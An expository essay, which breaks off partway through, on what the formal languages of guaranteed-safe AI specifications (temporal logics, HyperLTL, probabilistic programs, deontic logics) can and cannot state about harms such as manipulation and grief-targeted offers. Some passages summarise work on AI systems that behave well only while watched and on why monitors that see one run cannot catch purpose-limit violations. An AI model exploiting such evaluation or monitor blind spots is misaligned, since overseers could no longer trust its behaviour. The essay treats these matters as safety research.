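# Which harms the formal languages of AI safety specifications can and cannot state

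## Guaranteed-safe AI and what it means for a language to be unable to state a harm

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a mathematical proof that its effects always meet a stated requirement, or that the probability of violating the requirement is below a given limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and described the structure its members share. David Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has a funding programme on the same idea. The paper criticises current practice because testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. It draws a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within the decade and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate under 0.4% per decade. *The Singapore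 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included "guaranteed safety by design" among its research directions.

Such a guarantee covers only what the requirement states. Engineers have long written requirements against collisions, overdoses and break-ins. Nobody has comparable experience writing them against manipulation, damage to people's ability to know things, or slights to their dignity, and it is not clear that the available formal languages can express such requirements. A language can be called *unable* to state such a harm only once it is clear what a requirement can refer to and what would count as failing to state the harm.

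### The three parts of the design

In this design, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs change the world, and a *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. One of the paper's sketches concerns machines that synthesise DNA to order. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxic substances and to accept useful ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier must establish for each sequence that the risk stays under a conservative bound.

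In the formal version, a policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. A world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next (a set, because the modeller may not know which distribution is the right one). A specification is then a function

$$\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$$

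where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies and $M$ the set of all world models. It gives each pair a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number.

The function $\psi$ takes only a policy $\pi$ and a world model $m$. If two courses of events in the real world differ in a way that neither $\pi$ nor $m$ reflects, $\psi$ returns the same number for both, whatever its author intended. A specification can therefore mention only what the world model represents. Dalrymple and colleagues require the modeller to describe the world in enough detail to express the specifications of interest, but not to describe all of it. They also ask that the model cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification", but the specification itself determines which effects are relevant, so this requirement doesn't oblige anyone to model a harm that the specification omits.

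A specification can also mention a harm that the world model has no way to represent. In the paper's sketch of a household robot, the specification requires the robot to move safely around people and ensure that no harm comes to them. The world model, as listed, contains the layouts of homes, a range of household tasks and some constraints on the robot's own behaviour, but no people. Taken literally, the phrase about harm to humans has nothing to refer to. The sketch is only a few lines long and nobody would build from it, and the one for self-driving cars does list models of humans, with their preferences and objectives.

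A world model's accuracy is separate from the range of harms it can represent. If a proof covers $n$ steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then, according to the paper, one should believe that the real system keeps to the specification with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, this bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and about 37% over a thousand. The formula accounts only for mistakes about things the model represents, so a model with $\epsilon = 0$ can still lack any variable for whether a person understood what she was agreeing to.

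### What a specification may contain

Much of the literature on AI safety expresses good behaviour as a reward function, a numerical score for what the system does. The specifications in this design can express more, using probabilistic temporal logics (the chance of ever reaching a bad state stays below some figure), causal counterfactual queries (what would have happened had the system acted differently) and hyperproperties, which compare several possible runs of a system. They can also use a trained neural network as a predicate, for concepts that are hard to define by hand. The paper rules out scores without an upper limit. It should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the system is under no pressure to keep optimising.

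Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The first two columns below are theirs. The third shows where a word like "harmed" would get its meaning at each level.

| Level | What serves as the specification | What gives "harmed" its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges, who go by high-level intuitions and preferences | The judges |
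| 2 | A text in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | The AI system that reads the text |
| 3 | Hand-written formal specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | A written definition, where the property is simple enough to have one |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural components that tie human concepts to physical states | A trained network |
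| 5 | Specifications that an AI system assembles from parts, all of which humans audit | A definition that an AI system drafted and people checked |
| 6 | Hand-written formal specifications for comprehensive properties, at substantial effort | A written definition, now for the hard cases too |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | A written definition with nothing left over |

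The scale ranks specifications by how much they would protect if they worked. This is why level 4, which relies on networks that nobody can fully interpret, stands above level 3, where people write every line. A level-4 specification can include concepts that a level-3 one has to leave out, but the scale does not measure how sure anyone could be that the specification captures them correctly.

Writing specifications is routine in some fields, and the paper's main example is automated controllers. It is harder for systems that operate in open-ended settings. To state formally that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a designer would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who takes it.

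### Three families of languages

A temporal logic is a language for saying what must always, eventually or never happen. Its sentences combine basic statements using "and", "or" and "not", along with operators such as *next*, *always*, *eventually* and *until*. A typical sentence is "Whenever a customer asks for a human, a human eventually answers". The choice of language matters even for tasks that involve no harm to people. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares seventeen ways of telling a learning system what to aim for. It proves that linear temporal logic and four alternatives can each express a task that the other four cannot, and argues that none of the seventeen is both dominant in what it can express and easy to optimise with current techniques.

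Probabilistic programs are ordinary code with random choices. Each run produces one possible course of events, and the program defines a probability distribution over them. In the guaranteed-safe design, they serve mostly as world models. Engineers have used the probabilistic language Scenic to describe driving scenarios for self-driving cars, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that large language models could write such programs for domains too complicated to model by hand. A specification can then limit the probability of an event, for instance by requiring that fewer than one run in a million end with the car hitting a pedestrian.

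Physical world models describe the world through quantities such as position, charge, temperature and concentration. In the most ambitious version, modellers start from the fundamental laws and prove that each coarser model is a *sound abstraction* of the finer one, which means roughly that the coarse model allows for everything the fine one can do. A physical world model supplies a vocabulary but not a logic, so somebody still has to write the specification, in a temporal logic or as a bound on a probability. The vocabulary also has gaps, even for physical matters. According to the paper, even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

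### States, traces and the test for an expressive limit

All three families use the same few concepts. A *state* gives the value of every variable in the modelled world at one moment. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no statement about a state, such as "the account is overdrawn"; mathematically, it is the set of states in which the statement is true. A *trace* is a complete sequence of states the system could go through, $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ (some writers include the actions between states). A sentence of linear temporal logic is true or false of a whole trace, and a policy's score is the probability that the sentence is true of the trace it produces.

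*Invariance and Expressiveness* (Otto 2026), a handbook chapter on modal logic, examines what a language built on these notions cannot say by starting with the structures that the language describes. Writing a network down as a table requires listing its nodes in some order, but no sensible property of the network depends on that order. The modeller therefore first decides which differences between structures matter. A formula of a suitable logic then has the same truth value in any two structures that differ only in other ways, so the modeller's decision limits what the logic can distinguish.

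A language has an *expressive limit* with respect to a harm if there are two situations, one with the harm and one without it, in which exactly the same sentences of the language are true. Such a language cannot state the harm, because a sentence that did so would have to be true in the first situation and false in the second. One example involves a borrower and a model with one predicate, "this lender will lend".

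> Situation 1: the borrower can next go to only one lender, who will lend.
> Situation 2: the borrower can next go to either of two lenders, both of whom will lend.

Suppose the harm is dependence on a single lender, who can then dictate terms, and the language is basic modal logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" along with the operators *in some next state* and *in every next state*. Compare a borrower who has one lender with a borrower who has two, where each lender is a next state. The language's only predicate has the same truth value in every lender state, and these states have no next states of their own, so every sentence has the same truth value in all of them. "In some next state, X" is therefore true in both situations or in neither, and so is "in every next state, X". No sentence distinguishes the two situations, so no sentence states the dependence. Such a matching of states,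 in which every move on one side has a counterpart on the other, is called a bisimulation. Many temporal logics cannot express these differences either. Adding a counting operator, *in at least two next states*, would distinguish the two situations.

If a harm is present in one model and absent from another, and no sentence of a logic separates the two, then the logic cannot state the harm. Failing to find such a pair proves little, however. *On Expressive Power and Class Invariance* (Wang and Dechesne, 2009) distinguishes a logic's power to tell two models apart from its power to define a property with a single sentence, and a logic can have the first without the second. Suppose the harm is that a person can never get out of an arrangement, however many steps she takes. Basic modal logic has a sentence for "she can get out within one step", another for "within two steps", and so on, so some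 sentence separates any person who can get out from one who never can. But no single sentence covers every number of steps, so the logic cannot state the harm. Wang and Dechesne show that the two powers coincide for any logic with "and", "or" and "not" when there are only finitely many situations to sort.

### Four complaints that are not expressive limits

People who say that a formal specification cannot capture manipulation or dignity may mean something quite different from the case of the lenders.

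Often a harm is missing from a specification because somebody left it out. The paper's sketch for managing a data centre requires efficient allocation of computing power, compliance with the law and security, but it doesn't mention noise for the neighbours. Any of the three families could state a limit in decibels if a designer added the missing variable and rule. This kind of gap is an *omission*. It has the same effect on the guarantee as a true limit of the language, since a proof covers neither forgotten nor unstatable harms, but it is much easier to fix.

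A harm can also be statable even though no algorithm can reliably detect it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that if a language model can produce any finite string, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide, for each string, whether the policy forbids it. No such algorithm exists for the policy "no programs that ever perform an action on this list", although it takes only one line to state. Verification is often still possible, because a verifier has to prove something about one particular system, not classify every conceivable one.

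Measurement is a further difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding a chatbot to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, instead of forbidding harmful advice itself. This rule is easy to write once the world model has a variable for belief, but checking it requires a reliable way to read the system's beliefs, which is hard for black-box models. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the problem a general form. If a system can recognise that it is being evaluated, then a system with good aims and one that complies only while watched can produce identical observations. Under the paper's assumptions, an evaluator cannot determine from any finite set of behavioural tests which of the two is being tested. As with the lenders, two different things are not separated, but here the failure is in the evaluator's evidence. A world model with a hidden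 variable for the system's aims would distinguish the two systems, and a formula could mention that variable.

"Harm" is also a vague predicate, and in edge cases people dispute whether anyone was harmed at all. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, decline to define danger for this reason. In their example, Alice may consider a program safe if it damages Bob but not her, and the two may agree that a program is safe because neither sees any effect on themselves, even though it harms Eve. In such a dispute, each party can still write its own specification in the formal language, whereas an expressive limit would mean that no sentence in the language states the harm. The guaranteed-safe design can include these competing specifications because it allows a set of them or a probability distribution over several. Deciding which should count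 is a matter for what the paper calls collective deliberation, and changing the logic will not settle it.

### The naming objection

A logician can answer any claim that a harm is unstatable by pointing out that new predicates can always be added to a formal language. If we add a predicate called "dignity violated", we can state that harm by writing "always, not dignity violated".

The example of the lenders supports the objection. If we name them Northern and Southern and add a predicate for each, the sentence "in some next state the borrower is at Northern, and in some next state she is at Southern" is true in the second situation and false in the first. This removes the limit without adding a counting operator. A claim that a language cannot state something is therefore always about both a grammar and a set of predicates, and it conveys little until both are specified.

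Naming the lenders works because anybody can tell which lender is which. But for "dignity violated", someone has to specify the states in which it is true. Suppose the modeller instead adds the variable, sets it to *false* at the start and writes no rule by which any action changes it. By induction, it is false in every state, so the verifier proves that the system never violates anyone's dignity. It would prove the same of every other system, including one that constantly humiliates people. If the modeller lets the variable change arbitrarily at each step, no system passes, whether or not it violates anyone's dignity.

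Adding a predicate called "dignity" does not let a model distinguish situations that it represents as the same state. Let $\alpha$ be the abstraction that maps detailed situations to the model's coarser states. If $\alpha(w_1) = \alpha(w_2)$, then $P(\alpha(w_1)) = P(\alpha(w_2))$ for every predicate $P$, whatever its name. Suppose a care robot washes a patient behind a closed door in one situation and in front of visitors in another. A model that tracks only hygiene and skin condition may well represent both as one state, in which case no predicate on that model can classify the first as acceptable and the second as unacceptable. To separate them, the modeller has to add a variable for who is looking. This handles the visitors but doesn't settle what else dignity depends on.

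So the naming objection is correct, but whether a language has room for the word is trivial. The important question is what gives the predicate its meaning. Amer and colleagues similarly say that no impossibility theorem about "deception" follows until somebody has specified the property and the class of computations concerned.

In the best case, a new predicate is defined in terms of variables the model already has. The predicate is then an abbreviation for its definition, so the language could already state the harm without it. Dalrymple and colleagues define harm in general this way. They start with a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. They add a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every outcome and a default utility $d$, which represents what is normal in the context. An event $X = x$ causes harm if it led to an outcome $o$ with $u(o)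 < d$, and if some alternative $X = x'$ would have led to an outcome $o'$ with $u(o') > u(o)$.

Suppose an assistant advises a patient to stop taking a medicine, which leads to an outcome with a utility of 0.4, when the opposite advice would have led to one with a utility of 0.8. The assistant has caused harm if the default is 0.6 but not if it is 0.3, though nothing about the patient has changed. The definition is precise and a verifier could use it, but the utility $u$ and the default $d$ have to be supplied as part of the model, and most disagreements about harm are about those two inputs. The paper calls the definition just a starting point.

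When a term has no written definition, its meaning has to come from people's verdicts or from a network trained on examples, and the design allows both. A predicate may even refer to how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. Such a predicate is formal enough in its syntax, but its content depends entirely on what those imagined judges would decide.

A well-formed formal sentence is also a poor sign that its meaning is right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on the formal verification of plans made by AI agents, found that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are high in syntactic correctness but low in correctness of meaning, so verifying plans against them risks false assurance. A definition that is only approximately right is risky too. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that measurable proxies for "harm" often exist and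 may track people's judgement well in normal situations. But a system that optimises against such a proxy can make it diverge from that judgement, and the proof would still hold for the proxy.

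## What temporal logics can and cannot say about a sequence of events

Computer scientists developed temporal logics to check programs, and engineers now also use them to specify how robots, aircraft and cars should behave. Some harms to people depend on the order of events, such as operating on a patient before the patient consents. Others depend on how one course of events compares with another, and the most widely used temporal logic cannot express all of those.

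### Linear temporal logic

A sentence of linear temporal logic (LTL) combines predicates using "not", "and" and two temporal operators. $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ is true at a moment if $\varphi$ is true at the next one. $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") is true if $\psi$ is true now or later and $\varphi$ is true at every moment before that. The other operators are abbreviations, including "eventually", $\mathbf{F}\varphi = \text{true}\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi$, and "always", $\mathbf{G}\varphi = \neg\mathbf{F}\neg\varphi$. The weak until, $\varphi\,\mathbf{W}\,\psi$, is true if $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ is true or $\varphi$ stays true forever. A trace satisfies a sentence if the sentence is true at the trace's first moment. A system satisfies the sentence if all its traces do, as Finkbeiner explains in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025).

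Suppose a company runs a companion system, a chatbot that people talk to for company, and lets it make sales offers. Let $o$ mean "the system makes an offer" and $c$ "the user agrees to marketing". A safety rule in LTL is then

$$\neg o\ \mathbf{W}\ c$$

or "no offer until the user has agreed". Any violation happens at a definite moment, so a finite stretch of conversation is enough to prove it.

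A rule that something must eventually happen sets no deadline. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes a common form of such rules, $\mathbf{G}(p \rightarrow \mathbf{F}q)$, which would cover "whenever the user mentions suicide, a human counsellor eventually joins". A counsellor who joins a year later satisfies this rule. Metric temporal logic, an extension of linear temporal logic (LTL), can add a deadline to the "eventually" operator, $\mathbf{F}$.

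In 1983 Pierre Wolper showed that LTL cannot express "$p$ is true at every even-numbered moment" while leaving the odd moments free. Suppose a reviewer must read messages 0, 2, 4 and so on. The obvious attempt, $p \wedge \mathbf{G}(p \rightarrow \mathbf{XX}p)$, demands too much, because a reviewer who chooses to read message 3 would then have to read 5, 7 and every later odd-numbered message. The remedy is to add a variable to the world model that flips at each step, and a rule that $p$ is true whenever the variable is. Finkbeiner describes a stronger logic, QPTL, in which a sentence can introduce such a variable itself. Complaints about manipulation or dignity seem unlikely to depend on whether a moment is odd or even.

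### Branching time

LTL also cannot say that an option stays open. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because it looks at the tree of possible continuations from each state. It puts $\mathbf{A}$ ("along every path") or $\mathbf{E}$ ("along at least one path") in front of each temporal operator. If $d$ means "the user's account is deleted", then

$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,d$$

says that at every point, some continuation leads to deletion. Basic modal logic had no single sentence for "she can get out, however many steps it takes", and $\mathbf{EF}$ supplies one. It says only that some path leads out, though. Whether the user can take that path without the company's cooperation is a question of strategic ability, which needs other logics.

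Sogokon and colleagues say that LTL cannot express a rule of this kind, which requires that a robot can always reach a certain place. Two versions of the companion system illustrate why. In one, the user can at each step keep chatting or delete her account for good. The other has no delete button, so its only trace is endless chatting. The version with the button can also produce that trace, since the user may never press it. Any LTL rule that holds for every trace of the version with the button therefore also holds for the version without it, so no LTL rule can approve the first version and reject the second.

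CTL, in turn, cannot express the LTL formula $\mathbf{FG}\varphi$, for example "the system eventually leaves the user alone for good". A larger logic, CTL\*, contains both LTL and CTL.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "every path" and "some path" with a bound on the probability of the paths that qualify. The consent rule becomes

$$\mathbf{P}_{\le 0.001}\,[\,\neg c\ \mathbf{U}\ (o \wedge \neg c)\,]$$

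This means that the probability of an offer arriving before consent is at most one in a thousand. It does not specify what such a threshold implies for the people concerned.

### A companion system that targets grief

Let $v$ mean "the user may be grieving" and $o$ mean "the system makes an offer". For simplicity, suppose $v$ and $o$ each have a single truth value per conversation. System A may or may not make an offer, whether or not $v$ is true, so it can produce all four combinations. System B targets grief by making an offer to every user who may be grieving and to nobody else, so it can produce only $(v, o)$ and $(\neg v, \neg o)$.

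No LTL specification can be true of A and false of B, because both of B's traces are also traces of A. A specification that is true of A is true of all four of A's traces, including B's two, so it is also true of B.

Some LTL sentences distinguish the two systems, but only by being true of the harmful one and false of the harmless one. For example, "Always, $v$ if and only if $o$" is true of B and false of A, so the targeting system would meet a specification that required it and the even-handed system would not. In the example of the borrower and her lenders, by contrast, exactly the same sentences were true on both sides. This asymmetry between A and B is possible because a system can fail both an LTL sentence and its negation, when some of its traces satisfy one and some the other. To show that LTL cannot state the harm, it is enough to show that every LTL sentence true of the harmless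 system is also true of the harmful one.

A designer limited to LTL can still ban all offers to grieving users with $\mathbf{G}\neg(v \wedge o)$. Both A and B fail this stricter rule. It may well be better for a companion system, but it would make little sense for a pharmacy or an undertaker, whose grieving customers need to hear about what is for sale.

CTL works better in this small example because a sentence can state that there is a path with $v$ and $o$, a path with $v$ but without $o$, and so on for the four combinations. But real conversations have no fixed length, so a finite sentence cannot list every pattern of offers they might contain.

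### Comparing traces with HyperLTL

What the example needs is a way to mention several traces at once. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all its own traces lie in the set. A hyperproperty, as Kuske, Winter and Zimmermann (2026) define it in *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties*, is a set of *sets* of traces, and a system satisfies it if the complete set of its traces is a member. HyperLTL is LTL with "for every trace $\pi$" and "there is a trace $\pi$" in front, and each predicate carries the name of the trace it is about. The independence of offers from grief is then

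$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\,\exists\pi''.\ \mathbf{G}\big((v_{\pi''} \leftrightarrow v_{\pi}) \wedge (o_{\pi''} \leftrightarrow o_{\pi'})\big)$$

For any two traces $\pi$ and $\pi'$, there must be a third with the grief of $\pi$ and the offers of $\pi'$. A satisfies this because it has every combination. B does not, because if $\pi = (v, o)$ and $\pi' = (\neg v, \neg o)$, the third trace would have to be $(v, \neg o)$, which B never produces.

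The formula comes from computer security. Finkbeiner gives almost the same one for generalised noninterference, the requirement that an observer's view of a program be compatible with any secret input. In the example, grief corresponds to the secret input and the offer to what the observer sees.

Independence may also be too strict. Consider a considerate system, C, that makes offers except to users who may be grieving. Its offers depend on grief, so it fails, though few people would object to it. A one-sided rule works better here:

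$$\forall\pi.\,\exists\pi'.\ \mathbf{G}\big(\neg v_{\pi'} \wedge (o_{\pi} \rightarrow o_{\pi'})\big)$$

For every conversation, there must be another without any sign of grief that contains at least the same offers.

| System | Never an offer to a grieving user (LTL) | Independence (HyperLTL) | One-sided rule (HyperLTL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: any user may or may not get an offer | fails | passes | passes |
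| B: offers only to users who may be grieving | fails | fails | fails |
| C: offers only to users who show no grief | passes | fails | passes |

Only the one-sided rule singles out B. The logic can express either rule, but somebody has to decide whether all dependence on grief is wrong or only the exploitative kind.

The guaranteed-safe design relies on a property of LTL that HyperLTL lacks. If the world model is a sound abstraction, its traces include all of the real system's traces, so any LTL sentence true of all the model's traces is also true of the real system's. Independence does not carry over in this way. Suppose the real system is B, and a modeller who doesn't know when it makes offers cautiously allows for both possibilities. This adds the two traces whose absence makes B harmful, and the resulting model is A, a sound abstraction of B. The verifier then proves independence for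 the model while the real system targets grief. For the same reason, a later update that only removes behaviours preserves every LTL guarantee but can turn A into B.

Rules whose only quantifiers are "for every" do carry over. One of them, observational determinism, requires any two runs with the same public input to have the same output. But A fails it because A's offers vary at random.

Verification also takes more computation. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, report that the computation needed for a complete check rises by a further exponential with each switch between "for every" and "there is". The independence formula has one switch, which is still manageable for small systems. A method that needs less computation treats verification as a game. A refuter builds $\pi$ and $\pi'$ step by step,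 and a verifier answers each step by extending $\pi''$. If the verifier has a winning strategy, the property holds. The property sometimes holds even when no such strategy exists, because the verifier must choose each step of $\pi''$ before seeing how $\pi$ and $\pi'$ continue. Beutner and Finkbeiner also use HyperLTL to express what an agent knows, which matters for harms to people as knowers.

### Frequencies, and LTL among seventeen formalisms

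Whether a system satisfies a HyperLTL sentence, as defined here, still depends only on which traces are possible. A system that makes offers to 90% of grieving users and 10% of everyone else has the same four possible traces as one that decides by a fair coin toss for each user, so both satisfy the same HyperLTL sentences. A specification must refer to probabilities to distinguish the two systems.

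Subramani and colleagues, whose seventeen formalisms include LTL but not HyperLTL, judge each one by the rankings of policies it can produce. Under LTL, a policy's score is an average over its traces, and no such average can express strict independence. Compare four policies: never make an offer, always make one, make one only to the grieving, and make one only to the others. Let $q$ be the share of users who are grieving and $f(v,o)$ the value of a trace. Then

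$$J_{\text{never}} + J_{\text{always}} = J_{\text{only grieving}} + J_{\text{only others}}$$

because both sides add up the same four terms, $q f(v,o)$, $q f(v,\neg o)$, $(1-q) f(\neg v,o)$ and $(1-q) f(\neg v,\neg o)$. The two even-handed policies therefore cannot both score higher than the two that discriminate. (If holding back from grieving users counts as good conduct, the obstacle disappears, since a score can reward it.) Ordinary rewards have the same problem. Formalisms that score the whole distribution over traces at once escape it, and they stand higher in the paper's ordering.

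One advantage of LTL over ordinary discounted rewards is that its score can jump when a probability changes only slightly. Suppose a system runs forever and has a fixed chance of insulting the user each day. If that chance is exactly zero, "never an insult" has probability 1, but if it is even slightly higher, the system will almost certainly insult her at some point, so the probability drops to 0. A discounted reward would be nearly the same in both cases.

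### When a purpose limit cannot be checked one run at a time

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents that read mail, write files and call web services. In one example, an assistant scheduling a meeting may share when its user is free or busy, but its proposals may not depend on *why* she is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the calendar shows the same free and busy times, but the busy slot is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs and neither message contains anything improper, but the assistant breaks the rule because the interview changed its offer.

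The paper writes the purpose limit as a condition on every pair of runs $t$ and $t'$:

$$\text{low}(t)=\text{low}(t') \,\wedge\, D(\text{hi}(t))=D(\text{hi}(t')) \ \Rightarrow\ \alpha(\text{obs}(t))=\alpha(\text{obs}(t'))$$

Here $\text{low}$ is the declared purpose and other non-sensitive input, $\text{hi}$ is the sensitive context, $D$ selects the part of that context which the purpose authorises, $\text{obs}$ is what the agent discloses, and $\alpha$ keeps the aspects of the disclosure relevant to the policy. The limit cannot be reduced to a check on single runs exactly when two possible runs agree on everything to the left of the arrow and differ on the right. If no such pair exists, the authorised information determines the disclosure, and every system satisfies the condition trivially.

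Any run agrees with itself, so a system that only ever produced one run would satisfy the condition, whatever the run contained. A monitor that watches one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can therefore never flag anything, even with a better model inside it. The designer can accept false alarms, audit the agent offline on matched cases, or use a monitor that compares runs.

Pandey and colleagues then tried nine language models as judges, on ten scenarios with three repetitions each. When the models approved or blocked each action separately, eight blocked none of the 30 violating cases. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked three, but it also blocked one of 30 harmless controls. When shown both runs side by side, eight models flagged all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17. The scenarios were synthetic. The finding that none of six existing guardrails compares runs is based on their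 published designs, because nobody ran the code. Real agents may not commit the violation often, since an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no leak in 80 episodes. A first analysis of that audit had reported one because the software counted a word that differed between messages offering identical slots. What counts as a leak depends on $\alpha$, and Pandey and colleagues concede that choosing $D$ and $\alpha$ can take a lot of human judgement.

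The theorem applies to monitors that see only one run. A verifier with a model of the agent can compare runs. The paper's own tool does this by running two copies of a small model side by side and using a solver to search for a pair of runs that violates the specification. But the specification has to include the comparison, so a verifier given only LTL rules won't make it.

For an agent that acts partly at random, the condition is stricter than it needs to be. System A would fail it because its offers vary, even though they don't depend on grief. The paper therefore recommends statistical independence as the practical target. A monitor cannot confirm independence from a single run, and any finite number of runs can provide only statistical evidence for it. Another option is to prevent the dependence by producing each message from the authorised information alone. A companion system built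 this way could not target grief, but it also could not hold back an offer out of consideration for a grieving user.

### Why "must" is not "always will"

A specification states what a system must do. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), the legal informatics researcher Guido Governatori argues against translating "must" as "always will" or "eventually will", because an obligation remains an obligation when somebody violates it, and the law often prescribes what has to happen next. *Event Systems and Access Control* proposes such a translation as a first approximation, in which an obligation means that the required event eventually occurs.

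Suppose the companion system must not make offers to grieving users, and the company must give a refund ($r$) if it does so anyway. The direct translation is

$$\mathbf{G}\neg(v \wedge o)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\big((v \wedge o) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}r\big)$$

The refund clause doesn't affect whether the whole sentence is true. If the company never makes a forbidden offer, the clause is automatically true. If it does make one, the whole sentence is false whether the company refunds its customers or keeps the money.

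Duties that arise only when somebody has violated another duty are called contrary-to-duty obligations, and they are common in law. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds several in the EU's AI Act, including Article 20's requirement that providers correct high-risk systems that do not conform to the Act. Some also depend on time, because they apply when a body that once met a requirement no longer does.

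Governatori's main example is a fictional privacy act with three rules. Nobody may collect personal information ($A$) without a court order ($C$). Destroying illegally collected information before looking at it ($B$) excuses the collection. Nobody may collect medical information ($D$) unless they are permitted to collect personal information. He translates a prohibition of $A$ as $\mathbf{G}\neg A$. Permission is usually defined as the absence of a prohibition, so he translates a permission of $A$ as $\mathbf{F}A$, the negation of $\mathbf{G}\neg A$. He also adds an operator for violations that someone later remedies.

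In another trace, an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. This trace satisfies all the translated rules, so it counts as compliant. About a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, told Governatori without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. The error is in translating "$D$ is forbidden if $A$ is" as $\mathbf{G}\neg A \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\neg D$. Because the organisation did collect personal information, $\mathbf{G}\neg A$ is false, and the formula is true whether or not $D$ occurs.

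Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, because "permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". They sort every possible trace into one of three classes with plain LTL:

- fully compliant: $\mathbf{G}(C \vee (\neg C \wedge \neg A \wedge \neg D))$
- weakly compliant: $\mathbf{F}(\neg C \wedge A) \wedge \mathbf{G}(\neg C \wedge A \rightarrow \mathbf{F}B) \wedge \mathbf{G}(\neg C \rightarrow \neg D)$
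- violating: $\mathbf{F}(\neg C \wedge (D \vee (A \wedge \neg\mathbf{F}B)))$

The troublesome trace counts as "violating", as the lawyers said it should. In their version, too, $B$ may come at any later time, but they note that a real law would set a limit.

Governatori had already conceded that his paradox affects one particular translation, not LTL itself. But he considered sorting traces useless, because people must first work out which norms apply and when. He also argued that if the norms are derived from a system's permitted paths, the system always passes a check against them, so the check is uninformative. This last objection doesn't apply to Alechina and colleagues' formulas, which come from the text of the act and can be false of a system. The objection that people must do the legal reasoning first is harder to answer. The three formulas don't express that the organisation lacked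 permission, or why the ban on medical data depends on the ban on personal data. If the legislature adds an exception, a person has to work out the consequences again and rewrite the formulas.

So LTL can state which sequences of events comply with these norms, although it has no operator for obligation or permission. Grading them into three classes takes more than one formula. Subramani and colleagues point out that a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces a single trace, and an LTL formula gives that trace either 0 or 1, so no single formula can strictly rank three such policies. A verifier can test for each class separately, but someone has to specify outside the logic that weak compliance is better than violation.

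Several approaches put more of the reasoning into the formalism. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes a long line of work that adds a predicate for "a violation has occurred" and, in later versions, a label for the norm violated. With these labels, destroying the data in the privacy example would excuse the violation of the rule on personal information but not the violation of the rule on medical information.

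*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which deals with self-driving cars, defines an obligation as whatever is true in all the *best* available futures, rather than in all futures. An agent can therefore have a duty and fail to carry it out. An agent that ought now to see to it that something is true at the next moment may also no longer have that duty when the moment comes, because a bad choice can change which futures are best.

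In defeasible deontic logics, a specific permission can override a general prohibition. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, regard these logics as the natural framework for such norms, but they call using them effectively in learning agents an open problem. Solda, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) combine temporal and deontic reasoning in one logic and show how to translate part of it into LTL with only a polynomial increase in size. Within that part, people can write duties and exceptions directly, and a program can translate them into the LTL that a verifier checks.

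## What probabilistic programs can and cannot say about risk to people

HyperLTL sentences depend only on which traces are possible. A probabilistic program adds how often each one happens.

### Two policies with the same total

Suppose a financial assistant recommends products to its users, 10% of whom are vulnerable because of debt or illness. In the program below, `flip(p)` is true with probability $p$, and each run describes one user.

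```
vulnerable = flip(0.10)
if policy == "A":  risk = 0.02
elif vulnerable:   risk = 0.20
else:              risk = 0.00
loss = flip(risk)
```

Policy A exposes everyone to a 2% chance of loss, while policy B exposes the vulnerable 10% of people to a 20% chance and everyone else to none. A specification might require $P(\text{loss}) \le 0.02$, which PCTL can also express. A verifier checks this by adding up the probabilities of all runs that end in a loss. The total is 0.02 for policy A and $0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02$ for policy B, so both pass.

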